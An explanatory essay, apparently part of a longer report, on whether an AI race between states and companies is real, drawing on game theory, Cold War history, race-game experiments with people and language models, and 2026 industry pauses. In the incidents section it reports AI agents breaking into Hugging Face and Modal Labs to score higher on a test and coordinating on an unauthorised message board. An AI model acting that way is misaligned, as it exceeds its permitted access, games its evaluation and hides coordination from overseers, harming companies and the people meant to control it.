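| Armstrong and colleagues | Depends on the winner's chosen safety | Everyone | Anything from the winner's payoff down to the disaster payoff |
| Roussel and colleagues | 15% if the winner raced, otherwise none | Everyone | Anything from the winner's payoff down to 0, which is still above disaster |
| Catalini and colleagues | Not in the security formula | Not in the security formula | No separate payoff, only lower relative capability |
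| Tan | Higher with faster deployment | Everyone equally | Almost nothing |
| Stafford and colleagues | Falls as players learn | Both rivals | Less than the winner, but more than in a disaster |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Depends on the winner's chosen safety | Everyone equally | Anything from just below the winner's payoff down to the disaster payoff |

In deciding whether to race, how much racing raises the chance of disaster matters more than the overall chance. If AI would be equally dangerous, or equally safe, whether a state races or holds back, the state gains no safety by waiting. Surveys about the overall danger from AI cannot show whether racing would increase it.

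*Shared harm* makes restraint harder because the disaster also hurts states that hold back. Suppose the disaster in the stag hunt above hurt only the states that raced. A state that held back against a racing rival would then get 0 instead of −3, while racing would still give it −1, so it would hold back whatever its rival did.

*The size of the prize* depends on how long a lead lasts. If rivals can copy a breakthrough within months, W is small, and so is the reward for cutting corners. If the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, W is close to 1.

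*The loser's fate* determines how bad defeat is compared with disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, W and C affect the thresholds only through the ratio W/(1 + C), which is what a state loses if its rival wins safely, as a share of what it loses in a disaster. In their main example, a joint pause between two equal states is stable if this ratio is below 0.39. *Racing to the Precipice* calls the same ratio enmity. In its two-team example, where neither team knows anyone's capability, the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent when enmity is 1 to zero when it is 0.5.

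A government that sees defeat as the end of its country will put the ratio near 1 and race. A government that expects its country to survive defeat, weaker but still independent, perhaps because it still has nuclear weapons, should put the ratio much lower if it thinks a disaster could kill everyone.

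## Whether believing in a race creates one

Governments don't know the true payoffs in these models, so they act on what they believe about their rivals. Those beliefs come partly from speeches, newspapers and lobbyists. Some researchers therefore argue that talk of an AI race can cause one.

### How the belief could come true

The argument has three steps:

1. A government or company comes to believe that a rival is close behind, or already ahead.
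2. It cuts back on safety work, regulation or cooperation so that it can move faster.
3. The rival sees this, concludes that it is in a race, and does the same.

By then the belief is true, even if it was false at the start.

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race. Even without a race, the talk can make careful public debate look like a delay and push others into competing. A real race adds the temptation to cut corners on safety and governance, and it raises the risk of conflict whoever wins. Winning could also be dangerous if it left too much power in a few hands. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

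In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of China racing the US to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case and adds that a race to human-level AI does exist, but mainly between American companies. *Triple Risk* argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story becomes widely accepted.

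In game theory, believing in a race can create one only in some situations. In a prisoner's dilemma, both states race whatever they believe about each other, so a story about the rival doesn't change what they do. In a stag hunt, a state's choice depends on whether it expects its rival to hold back. In the earlier example, a state needed to be more than 67 per cent sure of its rival's restraint to hold back itself. A story that lowered its estimate from 75 to 55 per cent would lead it to race, and its rival would then be right to race as well.

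The strong version of the claim is that there was no race until people began to talk about one. The weak version is that the rivalry already existed, and talking about it as a race made it faster and more dangerous. The historical evidence better supports the weak version.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence had few ways to count such missiles, and Khrushchev's boasts encouraged high estimates.

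| Date | Soviet long-range missiles |
|---|---|
| US estimate, December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| US estimate, August 1958 | Perhaps 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| US estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual number, 1961 | 4 |

John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead, an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In fact, America led by about ten to one. Satellite photographs had largely settled the matter by September 1961.

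The first two steps fit well. Americans believed their rival was ahead and hurried missiles into service. The third step also fits, though less well. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly because he had so few that could reach the US from Soviet soil, and this led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range land-based missiles than the US. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that with better information about Soviet plans the US would not have needed such a large arsenal.

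But most of the American build-up, from about 40 land-based long-range missiles to more than 1,000 by 1967, came after the government learned the truth. McNamara said the Soviet Union could have built a large force, so the US had to insure against it. The air force also wanted far more missiles than it got, and few members of Congress wanted to vote against them. So correcting the false belief did not stop the build-up it had helped to start. And the two countries were enemies with nuclear weapons before anyone mentioned a gap, so the belief can't have created their rivalry.

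### The race against a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Physicists who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The fear was reasonable, given where the discovery had been made and how good German physicists were.

The Allies' belief that they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb was wrong from about 1942, when the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. The Allies did not know this and took risks to save time. In December 1942 scientists started the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a sports ground in the middle of Chicago, because a labour dispute had delayed the safer site outside the city.

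In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of that year because his reason for working on it was gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and the US dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

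Only one side was seriously racing, and Germany never sped up in response. But the mistaken belief about Germany helped start a real race with the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Spies later supplied much of the American design, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

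The case shows that a project can continue after its original justification is gone. By 1944 the bomb project had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan and the enormous sums already spent. The case doesn't show that the Allies should have ignored the danger in 1939, which would have looked very foolish if Germany had been close to a bomb. Somebody would also quite likely have built a bomb within a decade or two anyway.

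### How the race story reached Washington

The American story of an AI race with China dates largely from 2017, when China published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer, which cites the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones.

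In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave the story of an AI race official backing. It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Some of the people who then designed the Biden administration's export controls had worked for the commission or for think tanks that shared its concerns. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, as *Against racing to AGI* records.

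Many of those who promoted the idea of an AI race stood to gain from it. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war". Scale had won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan and used the rivalry to argue for more data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules. Some of these people clearly believe their warnings, and a financial interest doesn't make the warnings false, but it is a reason to want evidence from people who don't have one.

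The same caution applies to the critics. Transformer's account draws on a forthcoming paper that its reporter and Transformer's editor wrote with ÓhÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support for his view. Transformer also discloses that its main funder paid for two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy.

The July 2025 action plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race", calls for removing regulatory barriers, building AI infrastructure faster, buying more AI for the government and discouraging states from regulating AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind such plans, that a country should give up rules that might slow its developers because outrunning its adversary matters more. Senator Ted Cruz expressed this belief when he announced a hearing in 2025, saying he wanted to beat China by innovating faster and not to "saddle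 AI developers with European-style regulations".

Opponents of state AI laws had already used this argument in California. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China pull ahead. That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favoured AI development and to oppose policies that might help China.

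It is hard to tell how much the race argument affected policy. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that the bill targeted the largest models rather than the riskiest uses. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, although the ban's supporters had talked a lot about China. Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order on his first day in office, as he had promised months earlier. David Sacks then cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as proof that this had been right, but R1 came out the same day as the revocation, so he was using the race to justify a decision already made.

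Officials have also used the idea of a race to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, while Sacks used it to argue for selling American technology as widely as possible, so that the world would run on it. If both policies follow from the same belief, the belief alone cannot explain much about which one a government chooses. But it does seem to have made caution harder to defend under both presidents.

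### What Beijing says it wants

China's published plans do not describe a sprint to superintelligence. Transformer finds no mention of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry and help China cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious state-led attempt to build superintelligence would probably require.

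In public, Beijing also rejects the idea of a contest. Edemilson Paraná (2026) reports in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an essay for the state magazine *Beijing Review*, that Xi Jinping and Trump agreed in September that the two countries should draw on their strengths "rather than guard against each other". Such statements are weak evidence of what China does, because a country that was behind and wanted its rival to relax would say the same. Gao Wen's statement that "Development is paramount" is also not a call for restraint.

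One remark offers a little evidence for the third step. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the action plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Race talk would spread this way if the argument is right, but nobody has shown that the line changed Chinese policy.

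Others think the competition is real whatever people call it. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, argues that most countries can only choose whom to depend on, but that for the US and China AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post". Paraná does not go that far, but he also accepts that the technological rivalry is real. He describes a loop in which American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and Washington then sees Chinese advances as a reason for more restrictions. This would happen even if nobody used the word "race", because export controls hurt Chinese companies however American politicians describe them.

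The main weakness of the strong version is that Chinese leaders who lost access to advanced chips in 2022 could conclude that the US was trying to hold them back without being told there was a race. But American officials adopted the export controls partly because they believed in a race to AGI, so belief and action are hard to separate. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a group of Cambridge essays that sensibly argue that the accuracy of the race framing matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling and narrow political choices.

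### A race game with people

History can't be rerun without the false belief, but a laboratory can at least show how people behave once they are racing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online. Each player ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round, with these rules:

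- A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5.
- A safe choice earned 1 point if the rival was also safe and 0.6 if not. An unsafe choice earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one.
- The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine.
- The company in front at the end won 100 points. Tied companies split them.
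- A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance was a maximum, set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company had been unsafe.

Under these rules, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can expect about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 if it is 60 per cent and 7 if it is 90 per cent. But even at 90 per cent, a player has a strong incentive to make an occasional unsafe choice. In a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, a single unsafe choice carries a 10 per cent risk of a setback but is enough to win the whole prize, and is worth about 99 points.

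Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People facing a 90 per cent maximum risk played no more safely than people facing 60 per cent. Their appetite for risk, measured before the race with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose the unsafe option. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing these first results. Players in that group took more risks than those in the other two, so people did respond to danger.

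In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The odds were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks if their own last choice had been safe, but this result is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. For players whose last choice had been unsafe, the estimated effect was the reverse.

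Even the effect of the rival's last move is less certain than it looks. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against treating it as causal, because each move depends on all of both players' earlier moves. Their models explain only a small part of the variation between choices.

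Copying a rival's risky move resembles the third step of the self-fulfilling argument. But the experiment did not test the first step, because every participant was in a race and knew it. A direct test would give two groups the same kind of rival and tell only one group that its rivals were likely to cut corners. If that group took more risks, and its rivals then did too, the belief would have caused the increase.

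### The same game with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse*, on which Han and Fernández Domingos also worked, put AI models through the same game. Their rates of unsafe choices in the first five rounds differed enormously:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
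| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it did not respond to its rival as people did. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of people's next move, but a very weak predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Sonnet 5 was much safer than people overall but responded to its rival in a similar way to them.

Describing a company's executive as keen on risk rather than averse to it raised the models' rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, although the rules and payoffs stayed the same. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, retelling the game as a different story raised the rate from zero to as much as a third. That model may not have followed the game, however. It answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per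 cent.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 invented dilemmas, most with much higher stakes. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, without knowing what a rival state will do. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up. Each model played against itself, and on average the models reached the best joint outcome 61 per cent of the time. In prisoner's dilemmas they reached it 47 per cent of the time, ranging from 98 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast.

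Presentation mattered here as well. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models chose the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken. Given only the payoffs, they nearly always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Models seem to act more selfishly when a situation is presented as a contest over points, and critics of race talk fear roughly the same about governments.

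The most effective remedy was a trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side. In six models, this raised the share of best joint outcomes from 62 to 93 per cent. Reassurance about the rival sometimes made outcomes worse. In chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, a binding agreement raised the crash rate from 6 to 38 per cent. Models that expected the other driver to swerve often drove straight on. Persuading a government that its rival will hold back therefore helps only if that government would rather hold back too than take advantage.

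### From players to companies and governments

The human experiment makes it more believable that competitors copy each other's risks, even when they would bear the harm themselves. It can't show how often real developers do so. Its players were anonymous strangers who would never meet again, whereas companies answer to regulators and can lose customers and their reputations. A player's setback hurt nobody else, but an AI disaster could harm millions of people who had no say. Concern for those people might make a company more careful, or the company might take more risks because others would suffer most of the harm.

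The players also had better information than governments do, because after each round they saw exactly what their rival had chosen. An AI developer can see a competitor's products but usually not its safety work, and a government knows even less about a secret project abroad. A government is therefore more easily misled about its rival, and may copy risks that the rival is not taking. In the late 1950s, for example, American officials were responding largely to missiles that did not exist.

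The results from language models can't replace evidence about people, since one sentence about an executive's character can reverse what a model does. The results matter more directly if officials ask AI for advice in a crisis, because they could be advised to hold back or to accelerate in the same dilemma, depending on which model they used and how they described the rival.

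## Whether AI developers can slow down together

AI developers might slow down without a government forcing them to, if each expected the others to do the same and all would lose from a disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when this is rational for firms that care only about profit. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other, whereas many earlier models let each side choose only once.

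### Two firms and a moving safety line

Each firm picks a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, an all-out race. Its capability is the total distance it has covered. Safety, meaning the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger unless the more capable firm gets ahead of safety. While it is ahead, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means keeping capability level with safety by moving at speed g.

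A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's rises. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Let r be the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values profits that come later. If both firms pace, profits grow at g(α − β) a year, and the future is worth this many years of current profit:

pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

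If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms also face a constant yearly hazard of disaster, λ:

racing = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing pays at least as well when the first denominator is no larger than the second, which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger that pacing avoids each year. The right side is the profit growth it gives up.

If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, both invented numbers, profits grow at 20 per cent a year in a race and 10 per cent with pacing. Pacing is then worth at least as much as racing if the hazard is at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster per year. With a discount rate of 0.3, pacing is worth five years of current profit. Racing is worth 6.7 years if the hazard is 0.05, five if it is 0.1 and 3.3 if it is 0.2.

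### Why a better joint payoff is not enough

The comparison above can't show by itself that two firms will slow down together, because it leaves out what one firm could gain by breaking away. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would also be better off with mutual restraint, but both still defect.

In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, a firm gains nothing by breaking away, because its rival sees this at once and races too. The firm then gets the payoff from joint racing. Pacing can therefore be an equilibrium starting at the same threshold, 0.1 in the example.

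But racing can also be an equilibrium. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the firm paces, its profits grow at gα − β and it avoids the danger while it stays in front. If it races, its profits grow at α − β and it runs the risk λ. Racing is better unless λ exceeds (1 − g)α. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, this second threshold is 0.25.

| Yearly hazard once AI is ahead of safety | Equilibrium |
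|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

The middle row resembles a stag hunt. Both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the leader paces until a racing rival catches up, and then races too. The leader's payoff is about 1.5 per cent lower than if it had raced from the start. The loss is small, but a firm that cares only about profit would still race.

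Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 with everything else unchanged, they fall to 0.04 and 0.10, because pacing gives up less growth. A late start makes pacing harder, because if AI is already ahead of safety, even a complete pause leaves the firms exposed until safety catches up. With a hazard of 0.15 and the other numbers as before, a joint pause is worthwhile only if the wait is shorter than about a year. If the wait is longer, both firms do better by racing, even though they would have paced if they had started level with safety.

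The model leaves out some reasons to be more optimistic. Its firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and owners who also cared about the victims would pace at a lower hazard. The model also assumes that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, but a real company can move staff from capability research to safety. There are also reasons to be less optimistic, since there are more than two real developers and none of them knows λ.

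### Progress that rivals cannot see

Outsiders often learn about a new model only when a company releases it. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model by assuming that each firm sees its rival's progress after a fixed lag. One firm can then start racing unnoticed while its rival keeps pacing. When the rival finds out and starts to race, the first firm has a lead that it keeps.

Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive. With the same invented numbers as before, it is:

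| Yearly hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 22 months |
| 0.20 | 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any length |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is only just large enough to justify pacing, because a few months of hidden progress are then enough to make cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the time progress stays hidden by giving outside evaluators such as METR access to models before release.

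Unreleased AI systems can benefit their developers and endanger other people, but in the model they do neither. Companies use unreleased systems to speed up their own research, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI had not released. Evaluators therefore also matter because the danger can begin before a rival or the public knows that a system exists.

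### Five conditions and two promises

Before these events, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield had listed five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A company should be more willing to develop AI responsibly if:

- it trusts the others to do the same (high trust);
- it gains a lot when everyone is responsible (shared upside);
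- it loses little if it is responsible and the others are not (low exposure);
- it gains little by cutting corners while the others are responsible (low advantage);
- everyone does badly if nobody is responsible (shared downside).

The last four factors correspond to the four possible outcomes of a two-player game, and trust is each player's estimate of what the other will do. Askell and colleagues thought companies might underestimate how much their interests overlap, in which case correcting this mistake would help them cooperate.

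OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise depends heavily on trust, because OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. In late 2026 OpenAI's main competitor was Anthropic, founded by people who had left OpenAI to put more emphasis on safety. Karpf thought Anthropic was winning, and the two companies were still competing in December.

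Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, first published in 2023, included a promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, as saying that Anthropic had hoped its commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, which "hasn't materialized as of yet". Kaplan also argued that a company that stopped while others went ahead would lose credibility when talking about risks. Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent such policies, was that the promise had put pressure on staff to understate models' abilities in risk assessments, because a high estimate might trigger a pause.

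Anthropic kept the original commitment only for cases in which it has a substantial lead. In Askell and colleagues' terms, it will pause when its exposure is low. That is consistent with Kaplan's reasoning, but a promise that lapses whenever rivals are close does little to restrain a close race. Transformer concluded that voluntary commitments "simply won't work". Both companies held back later that year without having promised to, which is some reason to doubt such an absolute conclusion.

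### Incidents and pauses in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs, to score higher on their test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". About 1,200 agents took part in the test and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI then paused some of its training, slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra.

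A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and later 1,386. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down in case that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's own statement of support, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

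Amodei went further on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show how a dangerous AI might behave. Studying them for this purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now there was plenty to study, and he wanted time to do it. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each developer admits outside evaluators with access like that of an employee.
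2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Donald Trump refused, and Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

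OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a deal to test each other's commercial models for dangerous behaviour, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems*, which cites The Information. The deal could build trust, but it would cover only models already on sale, so it would not reveal hidden progress.

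On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. It has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

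Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia joined the accord, though neither had been part of the exchange on 12 September. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Nvidia sells chips to most of the other companies and would probably sell fewer if they slowed down. Neither man had to accept a limit on speed, because the four layers all concern checking models, however fast a company develops them. The accord does say it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

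On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last at least six weeks, or longer if safety work fell behind. Dozens of engineers had moved from capability research to safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued and made up for part of the delay. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on making later models more capable.

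A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a movable cap on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to show that it could control the risks at one level before moving to the next. They wanted to measure AI's intelligence by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admitted that companies calculate perplexity differently, so their results are hard to compare. This is a serious gap, because competitors need a common measure to keep to the same pace.

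### What lasted until December

| Action | What had become of it by early December |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause on Astra | Work resumed, and GPT-6 began reaching ChatGPT's paying users in October |
| Evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic had begun working with them, but the access was incomplete |
| The accord's outside auditors | Each company was to choose its own |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | Still in force, with January as the earliest end |
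| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Newly adopted, with Anthropic deciding which research it covers |

The evaluators matter most for joint pacing because they could shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi praises both companies for giving evaluators access but says neither has delivered the full access it promised. Even a company with nothing shameful to hide has trade secrets to protect. Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff, but a rival deciding whether to keep pacing would have to rely on METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence behind them.

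Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Only Anthropic knew the original date, and only it will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products in the meantime, including new versions of Claude in September and November. The post concedes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. So Anthropic probably moved the date. New products are also weak evidence against pacing, since a cheaper or slightly better model may not advance the frontier.

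A company that pauses alone can't control how fast the frontier moves. If it is level with a rival, the rival carries the frontier forward as quickly as before. If it is in the lead, the frontier slows only until a rival catches up. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause could therefore use up nearly half of a three-month lead. He also says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

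A coordinated slowdown can last longer than a unilateral one because no participant overtakes another. By December, both leading companies said they had slowed down, but each had decided for itself how much. This looks a little like the beginning of joint pacing, but it could as easily be two separate slowdowns that will end when one company decides the other is pulling ahead.

### Competition law

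An agreement between AI developers to slow down may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to conspire in restraint of trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat such an agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. The later National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, but less than an agreement to slow down would need.

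The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reports that a lawsuit in federal court in California already alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company illegally agreed to slow down, and that customers got less for their subscriptions as a result. The plaintiffs rely largely on the public replies to Amodei's essay on 12 September. They also cite the July statement in which employees acknowledged strong competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

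Lehane says OpenAI needs no exemption from competition law to discuss safety with its rivals. He may well be right about the talks he described. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* distinguishes those talks from any broader agreement to slow development. Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed an exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Someone familiar with the bill told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill. Neither the talks nor the exemption helps much with setting a shared pace, because companies can exchange warnings without agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

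Companies could also slow down without an agreement, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm slows down because it expects the other to respond in kind. American courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as proof of a conspiracy. But companies create these expectations by announcing what they will do and praising rivals who do the same, and the plaintiffs in the lawsuit use those statements as evidence. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid this problem, since companies could obey it without agreeing on anything among themselves.

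### Firms outside the pact

Suppose the leaders halve their speed while an outsider six months behind continues at full speed. The outsider catches up in a year. By then the leaders are six months behind where they would have been, so the slowdown has gained them as much time as their original lead. After that, they would have to speed up again or let the outsider set the pace.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends only on the most capable AI, so a developer that doesn't join a slowdown and is far from the frontier adds no danger until it catches up. It may also fall further behind if it has been learning from the leaders' models. But some developers are close enough to catch up soon. Endorsing an essay also does not commit anyone to slowing down.

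In reply, Amodei proposes regulation that covers all American frontier developers, including any that refuse to cooperate. His November essay sets out five elements for a law: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement, and pacing. For pacing, he prefers a rule that stops companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until safety measures catch up.

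He also wants the law to make companies wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve later ones. If such models arrived every four months, a 14-day wait would keep companies from using the newest one this way for about an eighth of the time, and a 90-day wait for about three quarters of it. Researchers could still use the previous model, so the law would slow self-improvement without stopping it.

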